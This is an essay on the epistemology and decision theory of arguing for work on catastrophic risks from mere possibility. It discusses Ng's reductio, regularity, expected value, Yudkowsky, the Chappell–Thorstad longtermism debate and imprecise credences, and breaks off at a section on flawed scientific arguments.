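# Is "We Cannot Prove It Impossible" a Reason to Work on a Catastrophic Risk?

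## The argument, the reply to it, and the terms both use

People who want the public to take a remote catastrophe seriously often point out that nobody can rule it out. The catastrophe may be an asteroid strike, an engineered plague, a physics experiment with an unforeseen result or a machine that escapes human control. The reasoning is much the same in each case: it could happen, it would be terrible, so somebody ought to work on it. Critics answer that almost anything could happen. The disagreement belongs partly to epistemology, the study of what people know and are entitled to believe, and partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term *mere possibility argument* for reasoning that goes straight from "this could happen" to a conclusion about what to do.

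### The argument

For some catastrophe C, the argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can prove that C is impossible.
2. So C has some chance of happening.
3. C would be extremely bad.
4. An extremely bad outcome that has some chance of happening deserves serious effort.
5. So C deserves serious effort.

Step 5 follows from steps 2, 3 and 4, as long as "some chance" means the same thing in steps 2 and 4. The move from step 1 to step 2 is weaker. It infers how likely something is from what people can prove, and most of the argument's problems start there.

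Few authors state the argument this plainly, but the AI researcher Steve Omohundro came close in a conference talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007). He cited a forecast that machines far more intelligent than people might arrive within ten to forty years, and said he did not know whether it was true. But he argued that "even the slightest possibility" of this made it absolutely essential to understand the technology in detail.

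The economist Wim Naudé gives a fuller version in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He writes that "it cannot be ruled out" that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas) will come into being, with a "non-trivial probability" of causing human extinction. He reports that many scientists therefore think even a small chance makes the work urgent. The passage gives a probability only for the second step, from AGI to extinction. The chance of extinction by this route is the chance that AGI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it does. Suppose the second figure is 10%. If all we know about the first is that it is above zero, the product could be anything from just above zero to 10%, so it has no useful lower limit.

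The opening premise also appears in work that does not draw the argument's conclusion from it. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, grants that extinction may seem unlikely but "cannot be ruled out as a possibility", then assesses how likely each cause is. On engineered pathogens, the review cites two researchers who think full extinction extremely unlikely but do not rule it out, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate for the coming century is as high as 1 in 30. All of them accept premise 1, but they differ widely on the size of the risk. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* makes two compatible claims in neighbouring sentences, that the evidence is insufficient to rule out an existential threat from future AI and that many experts see such a threat as "highly unlikely".

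### The reply

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, wrote the best-known recent version of the reply in October 2023, in a letter titled *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* in the company's newsletter, The Batch. Ng had asked people who feared that AI might cause human extinction how it could happen. They worried that a bad actor might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system might wipe people out inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species. Ng found these accounts frustratingly vague and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not prove it wouldn't, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find humanity and destroy it.

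This is a *reductio ad absurdum*. The critic takes the opponent's premises and derives a conclusion that nobody believes. Nobody can prove that the aliens will not come, and their coming would be as bad as anything on the list. So if steps 1 to 4 hold for C, they also hold for the aliens, for a fault in the computer that runs a simulated universe, and for any number of other hazards one could invent. No society could put serious effort into all of them, so at least one step must be wrong.

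Ng's letter contains a reductio of a form of argument and a report that the people Ng talked to had no better argument to offer. The reductio could be sound even if the report is unfair or out of date. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes it. Even if those figures are badly wrong, a person who gives one is claiming more than bare possibility, and Ng's example of the aliens does not answer that claim.

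All the reductio shows about C and the aliens is that nobody has proved either impossible. It does not show which step of the argument is faulty, and it does not make C any less likely.

A defender of the argument could accept the result and agree that the risk from aliens deserves effort. Hardly anyone does, but Naudé wrote his paper about the danger from an alien AI and complains that scholars neglect it. He models the problem as a game. Earth either broadcasts or keeps quiet, and a civilisation that hears a broadcast can ignore it, reply or strike. Being ignored and getting a reply are both worth zero to Earth, and destruction is worth minus one. A strike has some value for the aliens because it removes a future rival. Aliens with those preferences will strike, so Earth should keep quiet. Naudé argues separately, from the sheer number of planets, that other civilisations very probably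 exist. But the game is a form of the mere possibility argument, because it includes no probability that anyone is listening. Since a friendly reply brings Earth no benefit, any chance of a strike, however small, would be enough to make silence the better choice.

The more common reply is to point to a difference between C and the aliens, such as a known mechanism, a track record, or a measurement. This is a good answer, but anyone who gives it concedes that the case for working on C rests on that difference rather than on premise 1.

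### What "possible" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists several senses of "cannot". For example, nobody can be both a bachelor and married, nothing can travel faster than light, and Fred cannot be the killer because the evidence shows that he is innocent. All three claims may be true, but for different reasons.

*Logical possibility* is consistency with the laws of logic, as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it. A married bachelor is logically impossible, given what the words mean. *Physical possibility* is consistency with the laws of nature. A spacecraft that travels faster than light is logically possible, because it involves no contradiction, but it is physically impossible. *Epistemic possibility* covers whatever a person's or a community's knowledge does not exclude. As far as a detective knows, Fred might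 be the killer, until the detective learns that Fred was in another city that night. This discovery changes only the detective's information, not the facts about Fred or the murder.

An outcome can be epistemically possible and yet impossible in the strictest sense. The standard example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For a person who has no proof either way, it might be true or false. But mathematical truths do not vary with circumstances, so one of those two outcomes is impossible, and the person cannot tell which. Similarly, the laws of nature may rule out a catastrophe without anyone having noticed.

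People who say "We cannot prove it impossible" are normally asserting only this epistemic kind of possibility. Someone who says that nobody can prove the aliens won't come is describing what humans know, and hasn't shown that an attack across interstellar distances is physically feasible, let alone that anyone exists to launch one.

How hard people have looked also matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* retells philosopher Ian Hacking's story about a salvage crew searching for a wreck. The mate misreads an old log and announces that the ship may lie in a certain bay. No one knows anything to the contrary, but the log actually puts the wreck at least thirty miles further south. Hacking concludes that the mate's statement was false. It was not possible that the wreck was there, because a more careful reading of the log they already had on board would have excluded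 it. If Hacking is right, "nobody has ruled C out" means little until somebody has made the easy checks.

Accounts of possibility differ on what it takes to rule a claim out. On one account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person's knowledge rules out a claim only if it *entails* that the claim is false. By this extremely demanding standard, surveillance footage of the butler committing the murder does not rule out his innocence, and a person whose evidence consists only of experiences "might" be standing on the moon. A laxer account counts a claim as possible if its probability, given what the person knows, is at least some threshold *x*, and as ruled out if its probability is lower.

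The argument has a different weakness under each account. Under the entailment account, premise 1 is true of C, but it is just as true of the moon, so the "some chance" in step 2 may be too small to matter. Under the threshold account, step 2 does follow, because "possible" now means "at least *x* likely". But the speaker then has to support premise 1 by showing that C meets the threshold, and being unable to disprove C doesn't show that. The argument looks strongest to a reader who applies the entailment account to premise 1 and the threshold account to step 2.

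The slip is easy to make in ordinary conversation. The philosophers Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew hold that nearly every claim about the world is epistemically possible, so it is odd to mention that any particular one is. When someone does mention it, listeners assume they have a special reason. If an engineer says that a dam might fail tonight, listeners will suppose the engineer has seen a crack, even though, on the entailment account, the same remark would be true of any dam on any night.

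### Why nobody can supply the proof

Ng compared the task of showing that AI could not cause extinction to "proving a negative". Negative claims can be proved, and mathematicians do so all the time. For example, no two even numbers add up to an odd one. If the numbers are 2*a* and 2*b*, their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is even. This proof covers every pair of even numbers, and no observation could overturn it, because it relies only on the definition of "even" and the rules of arithmetic.

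A proof that some event cannot happen in the world needs at least one premise learned from experience, either a law of nature or a measured quantity. Reasoning alone cannot rule out that the laws differ from what physicists think they are. Suppose a physicist deduces from an accepted theory that a certain experiment cannot set off an explosion. Even a flawless deduction proves only that there will be no explosion if the theory is true and applies to this experiment, so the conclusion is as doubtful as those two conditions.

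Premise 1 therefore holds for nearly every event that is not self-contradictory, so critics can easily find parallels. It also follows that no activity, however safe, could meet a demand for proof of impossibility. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes how people act without such proof. They treat well-supported beliefs as provisionally certain, because human minds are too limited to keep every question open at once, and they reopen a question when the stakes rise. In Hansson's example, a man opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows that it is unloaded. If someone then points it at his head and asks whether they may pull the trigger, it is not unreasonable for him to say no.

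The revolver example is about the best support that step 4 has, since a tiny doubt is enough to decide the matter when a life depends on it. But the example has two features that a given C may lack. People have died from guns that somebody had checked, so experience supports the doubt, and a person gives up nothing by refusing.

### Credence, expected value, risk and uncertainty

Most theorists want a number to get from "some chance" to a decision. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain tomorrow is fairly confident it will rain. In the Bayesian picture of rationality, every claim about the world gets a credence, and no claim outside logic gets a credence of 1. On that view, premise 1 supports a credence in C above 0, but nothing more definite.

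The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Hansson's example, one option carries a probability of 0.001 of an event that kills 50 people, and the other carries a probability of 0.1 of an event that kills one person. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 for the first and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the second. A decision-maker who goes by expected value picks the first, although its worst case would kill fifty times as many people.

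Hansson doubts that reason compels this choice. Expected values are a reliable guide when events are numerous. If the correct expected number of road deaths in a region is 300 a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, the rule will save about 100 lives a year. But a single rare event doesn't average out. The outcome may be 50 deaths, or one, or none, but never the expected 0.05. A nuclear war is the extreme case, since no number of other decisions could offset it. Step 4 is therefore open to question even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

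Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the probabilities are known and of *uncertainty* when they are unknown or very imprecise. Hansson notes that only idealised dice and coins are clear cases of risk, and that almost every real decision is made under uncertainty. This includes many decisions for which experts have supplied an exact probability, because the experts may be mistaken.

Suppose that in Hansson's example, nobody knows the probability of the event that kills 50, except that it lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected deaths then lie between 0.005 and 0.5. The other option's 0.1 expected deaths fall inside that range, so we cannot tell which option is better. The ranking changes at a probability of 0.002. If we know only that nobody can prove the probability to be zero, it could be any value above or below 0.002. Raising the stakes lowers this threshold but does not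 remove the difficulty. If the event would kill 50 million people instead of 50, the threshold drops to two in a billion, and we still cannot tell from premise 1 whether C is more likely than that.

### Three conclusions of rising cost

"Serious effort" in steps 4 and 5 is vague, and a good part of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by it. The least demanding conclusion is that nobody should *dismiss* C, meaning treat the question as closed. A more demanding one is that somebody should *investigate* C, which takes money and capable people's time. The most demanding is that society should *pay for or forbid things to prevent* C, such as by building defences, giving up a technology, or making its developers apply for licences.

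In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy research institute RAND, judges each of these separately. His team looked for ways an AI could kill every human with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, and found that it would be very hard but not completely out of the question. Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. He thinks safety research is worth the investment, partly because it also reduces lesser harms that are more certain to occur, which would be a reason to do it even if extinction were impossible. He rejects shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about the benefits they would lose.

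Once the three conclusions are separated, some opponents disagree less than they seem to. Omohundro's "slightest possibility" was a reason to *understand* self-improving machines. Ng's main worry was about regulation, in particular government licences for large AI models, which he thought would slow innovation and hurt open-source developers. A person could agree with both. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, could not easily do so. Fortune (2025) reported that he called even a 1% chance of extinction "not acceptable". This is a strong version of step 4, with a figure in place of "some chance", because calling a risk unacceptable implies that it should be prevented. Naudé also goes well beyond investigation. Besides more research into why nobody has yet detected aliens, he recommends faster AI development and sustained economic growth as protection against them.

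Ng reports that some high-school students had become apprehensive about AI because they had heard that it might lead to human extinction, and they did not want to be part of that. If he is right, a warning may harm the people who hear it even when it takes no effort to issue.

### Where the disagreements fall

When physicists publish a calculation to show that some disaster cannot occur, people dispute whether it makes premise 1 false or whether the premise still holds because the calculation might contain an error. The move from premise 1 to premise 2 raises a larger dispute about how to get from "possible" to "how likely" for an event that has never happened. Hardly anyone disputes premise 3 where C is human extinction. They disagree about combining it with premise 4, and about whether large enough stakes can make up for any probability, however small.

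Another objection to premise 4 is that effort against C may itself cause some other disaster that nobody can prove impossible. Lawyers and regulators argue over the same premise when they ask who has to prove what before a government may step in. The choice between studying a hazard and paying to prevent it concerns step 5. The reply also has a weak point, which is its assumption that C is on a par with the aliens and the failing simulation. Testing that assumption means comparing actual hazards one by one. For AI, the first question is whether the people who fear a catastrophe rely on premise 1 at all.

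## From "possible" to "how likely"

Step 2 of the mere possibility argument, that C has some chance of happening, could mean either that the probability of C is above zero or that it is high enough to affect a decision. There is a respectable case for the weaker claim, but the argument works only if the stronger one is true.

### The case for never using zero

In 1650 Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland and begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The statistician Dennis Lindley named a rule after him, that nothing except logical truths and falsehoods should get a probability of 1 or 0. Lindley would leave a little probability, perhaps 1 in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. If you gave it a probability of 0, you wouldn't change your mind even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

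Philosophers know Cromwell's rule as *regularity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states it as a norm: anyone who has a credence in a logically consistent claim ought to have one greater than 0. The usual argument for it comes from the way Bayesians learn. They start with a *prior*, the credence they have before the evidence comes in, and revise it by Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

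P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) is 0, then P(H | E) is 0 for any E. Suppose a stranger has two fair coins and one two-headed coin, picks one, tosses it three times and gets three heads. If your prior for the two-headed coin was 1/3, your credence rises to 80%, because (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/8) = 0.8. If your prior was 0, your credence stays at 0 no matter how many heads come up.

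A second argument is about betting. If your credence in a claim is 0, you should think $0 is a fair price for a promise to pay someone a dollar if the claim is true. But if you give that promise away, you can lose money and can't make any. Others argue that because 0 is the lowest possible credence, it ought to express certainty that the claim is false, and people who can't exclude a claim are not certain that it is false.

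### Objections to regularity

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran answers each of these arguments in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014). Some definitions of conditional probability allow a credence to rise from 0 if the person learns something else that also had credence 0. When a bet's expected value is exactly zero, a person can refuse it because losing is possible. And a credence need not describe a person's whole state of mind, so someone can give two claims credence 0 while regarding only one of them as possible.

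Easwaran also gives cases in which 0, or something very like it, seems to be the right probability for something that could happen. Suppose the centre of a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a square board. It has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in a central strip a hundredth as wide as the board, and a 1 in a million chance of landing in one a millionth as wide. The exact centre line lies inside every such strip, so the chance of landing on the line is smaller than any positive number you can name, yet the dart's centre might land there. A fair coin tossed for ever could also come up heads every time, although the probability of that is below 1/2ⁿ for every *n*.

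The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to save regularity from such cases with *infinitesimals*, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* describes a problem with this solution. Moving a set of possible outcomes without changing its shape can change its probability, so laws of physics that treat all places and times alike could not determine such probabilities. The debate continues, and *Not staying regular?* (Thong 2025) shows that four claims about rational credence cannot all be true, although three have defenders and the fourth is at least plausible.

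This does little to help someone who wants to dismiss C. The hard cases involve infinitely long sequences or infinitely precise outcomes, and "a plague kills everyone" involves neither. Cromwell's rule is good advice for ordinary hazards, and a critic of the mere possibility argument can accept it without giving up the criticism.

### "Above zero" sets no lower limit

Regularity permits a probability of one in three, but also one in 10¹⁰⁰ (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), because both are above zero. It constrains beliefs so little that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person can obey both regularity and the laws of probability and still never generalise from data, however much they have.

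If the reason to avoid a probability of 0 is that evidence should be able to change our minds, some positive probabilities may also be too low. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) points out that humans can make only finitely many observations before time runs out, so they could never confirm a theory that started with a low enough prior. By this reasoning, nobody should have given the theory of relativity a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

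A defender of the argument might use this to set a minimum credence in C, but that minimum would be very low. Suppose each new observation is ten times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each observation then multiplies the odds by ten, so twenty independent ones raise odds of 1 to 10²⁰ to even. A person can therefore have a credence of 10⁻²⁰ in C and still be open to evidence about it.

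The fact that a hypothesis hasn't been disproved doesn't guarantee it any fixed probability above zero. The probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses add up to at most 1, so the average probability of *n* such hypotheses is at most 1/*n*. Catastrophes are not always mutually exclusive, since an asteroid could strike during a plague, but at most one hazard can be the main cause of human extinction. If someone lists 10,000 candidates for the main cause, none of them disproved, their average probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and no more than 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or higher. People can keep adding candidates without limit, which lowers the maximum average further.

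This is only an average, so one of the 10,000 might have a probability of 30%, with the rest sharing what is left over. But showing that C is the exception takes evidence about C in particular.

Adding detail to a story also lowers its probability. Suppose a story in which C comes about has five independent steps, each with a probability of 10%. The probability that all five happen is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. No single step sounds far-fetched, so a listener who accepts each one may not notice how unlikely the whole story is.

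People also misuse this calculation. The steps may not be independent. If the first has a probability of 10% and each later step has a probability of 90% once the earlier ones have happened, the story's probability is about 6.6%, or 1 in 15. There may also be other ways for C to happen. If a thousand stories each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, and no two could both come true, their probabilities add up to 1%. C is at least as likely as any one story that ends in C, and may be much more likely.

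### Singling a hypothesis out

Eliezer Yudkowsky is best known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, but in two essays he attacks arguments from bare possibility. In *But There's Still a Chance, Right?* he recalls telling a man who did not believe in evolution that humans and chimpanzees share 98% of their DNA. The man suggested that this might be a coincidence. Yudkowsky said the odds against that were something like two to the power of 750 million to one, a number with about 226 million digits, and the man replied that there was still a chance.

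He was right if "a chance" means a probability above zero. But he treated that chance as a reason to keep taking his view seriously, and the probability is too small to be one.

One reader's comment on *But There's Still a Chance, Right?* fairly objects that any particular string of a hundred random digits had only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of coming up, yet people who see such a string don't conclude that it wasn't random. A tiny probability counts against a hypothesis only when another hypothesis makes the observation more likely and is not too implausible to begin with. Yudkowsky gave the probability of the similarity if coincidence were the cause, but he needed the probability that coincidence was the cause, given the similarity. Here the second is easy to infer from the first, because common ancestry is a plausible alternative that predicts the similarity.

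His other essay, *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009), is about how a hypothesis gets attention in the first place. In its example, police in a city of a million people are investigating a stabbing with no witnesses and no fingerprints. A detective with no evidence against Mortimer Q. Snodgrass proposes that they consider him, since he could have done it. The detective doesn't claim that Snodgrass is guilty, but Yudkowsky thinks that even proposing to spend time on the idea is a mistake and wrongs Snodgrass.

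Part of his reason is quantitative. He measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves a field of equally likely candidates. Cutting a million suspects to ten takes about 17 bits, and getting from ten to one takes only about 3 more. So most of the evidence needed to convict Snodgrass goes into putting him on a list of ten, and the detective has skipped that step.

The other part of the reason is psychological. Suppose three detectives each name a personal enemy as the suspect, one with brown hair, one with black and one blonde. A witness then reports seeing a brown-haired person leave the scene, and the police conclude that it was Snodgrass, the brown-haired suspect. If a third of the city has brown hair, the sighting raises the probability that Snodgrass did it from 1 in a million to 3 in a million. The increase feels much larger because the police were comparing him with two people instead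 of the whole city.

A critic might say that this is a bad idea for anyone with human biases, but not an error of logic. That seems right. An ideally rational detective could consider Snodgrass, give him a 1 in a million chance of being guilty, and move on. But the people who decide which catastrophes to worry about have human biases, so it is still a bad idea for them.

Yudkowsky's standard is not very demanding. An informant's hearsay would justify investigating Snodgrass, even if no court would admit it. Similarly, someone who wants attention for C needs some reason to pick it out from the other things nobody has disproved, but that reason can fall far short of proof. The fact that nobody can disprove C is not such a reason, and Yudkowsky lists talk of how you "can't disprove" an idea among the habits of bad reasoners.

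### Is one credible model enough?

Some people argue from a small credence rather than from bare possibility. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (October 2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued that the expected stakes are high if even one credible model of the world implies extremely high stakes. By "credible" he meant that the model deserves a credence of, say, 1%.

Suppose you have 99% credence in a model on which a project is worth 1 unit, and 1% in a model on which it is worth a million. The project's expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,001 units. Nearly all of that comes from the model that is probably wrong. So showing that the stakes are very likely low does little to show that the expected stakes are low.

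Chappell was defending *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. One objection to it is that if every century carries a high risk of extinction, preventing one extinction only gains a little time before the next threat. The *time of perils hypothesis* would answer this objection. It holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad had argued in an earlier paper that the hypothesis is "probably false". Chappell answered that longtermists don't need it to be probable. To dismiss the high stakes, a critic would have to show that its probability is vanishingly small.

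Chappell cautioned that another possibility of similar size might point the other way and cancel the first. When a reader pressed him on this, he explained that a 1% chance of enormous stakes adds a large amount to the sum, but other terms might outweigh it.

In December 2025, Thorstad named this kind of reply the *nontrivial probability gambit* in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. A critic says that a claim is initially implausible and that nobody has produced enough evidence for it. The defender doesn't directly contest either point, but says that the claim deserves some nontrivial probability and that the argument needs nothing more. Thorstad objects that the argument then rests entirely on that probability, which no new evidence supports.

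His purest example comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who imagines a future technology that doubles the number of happy minds with each fixed addition of energy and writes, "I wouldn't bet on such a scenario, but it's not impossible." The blogger then supposes that the odds are 1 in a trillion and mentions a population of 2 to the power of a quadrillion. That number has about 300 trillion digits, and multiplying it by 1 in a trillion removes only twelve of them. The blogger gives no reason for choosing 1 in a trillion over some far smaller number, so the argument still rests on mere possibility.

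Thorstad replies to the gambit with what he calls the *naming game*, in which anyone can name more claims with low probability and high stakes. On the "time of carols" hypothesis, everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. On the "time of Carol" hypothesis, a dictator named Carol will torture all living things for a very long time. The sensible answer is that both claims are very implausible, rather than to invent a benevolent Darryl to balance Carol, a move familiar from the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. Giving that answer means arguing about how likely the claims are.

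He also thinks people underestimate how common very low probabilities are. He would readily give the time of carols a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Competing claims about the future can't all be true, so most detailed ones must have tiny probabilities. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis behind the largest estimates of value are quite detailed. For them to be true, the risk of existential catastrophe must be perhaps 10–20% this century, fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad doubts that we should give this combination a probability anywhere near 1%, and says it is not obvious that we should give it even 10⁻¹⁵.

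Each time longtermists repeat the gambit, they add another claim that must be true. If that claim has a probability of only 1%, it divides the project's expected value by a hundred. Suppose a project would be ten billion times as good as the alternative if five such claims all held, and worth nothing otherwise. If the claims are independent, the project's expected value is only equal to the alternative's. A dozen claims would divide the value by 10²⁴. Thorstad allows that longtermists may be able to use the gambit once without losing their case, depending on the numbers. He adds that some moral arguments for longtermism require its projects to be *much* better than the alternatives, so these arguments allow even smaller reductions in expected value.

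Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, using 1% as an illustration for readers who already found it reasonable, and had not tried to persuade anyone who thought the right figure was negligible. His original post supports this, since he wrote in a footnote that people are "perfectly entitled" to assign vanishingly low credences when they sincerely think them warranted. He also thought the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. Someone else in the discussion gave a good reason for the difference: people generally want to avoid extinction and will work to keep the risk low, but nobody is working towards an eternity of carols.

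Chappell also denied that sceptics are entitled to treat their own priors as the default. He thought some of Thorstad's assumptions were strong and implausible, such as the claim, which he attributed to Thorstad, that humans could not possibly settle other star systems within two thousand years. In his view, a critic who exempts such assumptions while demanding extensive argument from the other side is "stacking the deck". Thorstad replied that his academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that he had left his own probability out of the paper because he had not given adequate grounds for one. Chappell said this did not address his complaint that the paper gave the impression that "probably false" was enough to undermine longtermism, when the real issue was whether the probability was negligible.

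Chappell is right about the arithmetic, so a critic who shows that C is 99% likely not to happen has not shown that it is safe to ignore. But Thorstad is right that putting the probability at 1% is a substantial claim. A participant in the discussion illustrated this by imagining a group of seven-year-olds who have to say whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, the 20th or the 200th power of distance. If you give each wrong answer a weight of about 3%, to be on the safe side, the average exponent is about 9, which contradicts everything known about gravity. Even a small weight on an extreme model can badly distort the average when nothing supports the model.

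The dispute about priors is harder to settle. The counting argument favours Thorstad when a claim is very specific, but the number of rival claims depends on how finely one divides up the future. "The risk will fall a great deal and stay low" covers many more futures than the time of carols does. Toby Crisford, commenting on Chappell's post, showed how easily a change of framing can reverse a judgment about who is overconfident. Giving the time of perils a probability of 10⁻²⁰ sounds wildly overconfident. But giving it 10% seems to commit a person to a tiny probability that humanity, if it reaches some distant century, will die out in that century, which also sounds overconfident.

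Crisford later withdrew the objection because he realised that the risk could fall slowly, to 1/*N* in century *N*, without ever looking extreme. It would be 2% in the 50th century and 1% in the 100th. The chance of surviving *N* centuries is then about 1/*N*, and the expected length of the future in centuries is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which has no upper limit. He may have conceded too much, because the sum grows so slowly that after a billion years, or ten million centuries, it has reached only about 17 centuries. The stakes over that period are enormous only if the future also becomes much more valuable as it goes on, for example because the population grows, and that assumption needs support as well.

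### Treating the unproved as impossible

Critics of the mere possibility argument can make the opposite mistake. Failing to prove that C will happen, or even that it is likely, does not show that its probability is zero. Scott Alexander discusses this error in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He calls it the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, which is to argue that a situation is completely uncertain, so it will be fine.

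Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, and that an existential catastrophe is a "distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine. Alexander could not find a good argument in this and examined three that Cowen might have meant.

One was a rule that anything unproved gets a probability of zero. He rejects it with an example from the start of the coronavirus pandemic. As he tells it, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, but they meant only that nobody had studied it. The same doctors then shouted down proposals for quarantines and other precautions. The virus did spread between people. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that people have looked for it.

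Cowen might instead have been relying on a low base rate. This is often reasonable. If nothing suggests that a drug cures cancer, it probably doesn't, because most things don't. But it is not always clear which base rate to use. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture began, and none has killed everybody. Alexander, however, counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species of human ancestor replaced an earlier one, and each time the earlier one died out. The first comparison suggests a risk from advanced AI of about 0% and the second a risk of about 100%. Neither number means much without a reason to think the comparison is a good one.

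The third candidate is to list a hundred outcomes and give each 1%. Alexander imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might want to trade, study us, convert us to their religion or kill us, and we could extend the list until being killed had a probability below half a percent. This misuses the 1/*n* rule, which limits the average probability of the items on a list but doesn't show that they are equally likely.

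Alexander's rule for total ignorance has a similar problem. He says that if you know nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. But you would know just as little about whether bloxors are some other unfamiliar thing instead, and three mutually exclusive statements like this can't all have a probability of 50%. So total ignorance doesn't lead to 50% any more reliably than to zero, and Alexander's point that people have to present a specific case applies whether they argue for a high probability or a low one.

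Yudkowsky gives the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. As Yudkowsky remembers it, Fermi said nuclear energy was fifty years away, if it was possible at all, about two years before he oversaw the building of the first nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi made up the fifty years, and he thinks that inventing a sceptical number is as bad as inventing an alarming one. If someone had told Fermi to multiply small probabilities by large stakes, he could have invented a smaller probability and ignored the problem with a clear conscience.

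### Do imprecise credences help?

If any single number would be made up, it might be more honest not to give one. Many philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, we should sometimes have an *imprecise credence*, a range such as 10% to 80%. The philosopher Adam Elga, who opposes this view, gives an example that shows its appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? It is hard to see why 40% would be a better answer than 30% or 55%.

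As Easwaran reports, Elga argued in 2010 that there is no reasonable theory of how to make decisions with imprecise credences. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, then immediately offers you the reverse, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both bets makes you $5 whatever the weather, so it would be foolish to turn both down. But the first bet has a positive expected value only if the probability of rain is below 60%, and the second only if it is above 40%. Your range includes probabilities on both sides of each threshold, so a permissive rule makes each bet optional. You may therefore refuse both and miss out on a certain $5.

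You could use the midpoint of the range, 45%, and accept both bets. But evidence too thin to justify a credence of 45% hardly justifies betting exactly as if you had one. A defender could say that a sensible person would foresee both offers and take the first bet to avoid ending up with neither. Elga would answer that once the first bet is gone, it doesn't affect what the second one pays. Easwaran thinks any good reply to Elga must use more than a single expected value.

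Imprecise credences also affect the dispute about longtermism. Chappell had argued that it makes no difference if we might be clueless about the far future, because an action's expected effect is zero on models where we have no idea what it will lead to and positive on models where good things tend to have good results, so the total is positive. Anthony DiGiovanni objected that this fails if expectations are imprecise. Suppose an action's expected value could be anything from −1,000 to +1,000. A small reason in its favour might raise both ends of the range by 1, and we would still not know whether the action was worth taking.

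For C, an imprecise credence is at least an honest way to describe ignorance. If all we know is that nobody has disproved C, the range runs from just above 0 to just below 1, as it does for Ng's aliens. A permissive rule then allows us either to work on C or to ignore it. Under a more cautious rule, we judge each option by its worst expected value anywhere in the range. In Elga's example, we would then reject both bets, because each loses money on average at one end of the range. Applied to catastrophes, this rule would require us to prepare for C, the aliens and the failing simulation as if each were almost certain. To avoid that, we would need evidence about the particular hazard that lowers the top of its range.

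## What remains after a scientific argument that a catastrophe cannot happen

For a few hazards, physicists have argued from known laws and observations that a particular disaster cannot happen, or that its probability is below some tiny number. Such an argument may not settle the matter, mainly because it could contain a mistake.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose scientists calculate that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that readers should not simply adopt this figure, because it is the probability of the catastrophe *if the scientists' argument is sound*, and the argument might not be.

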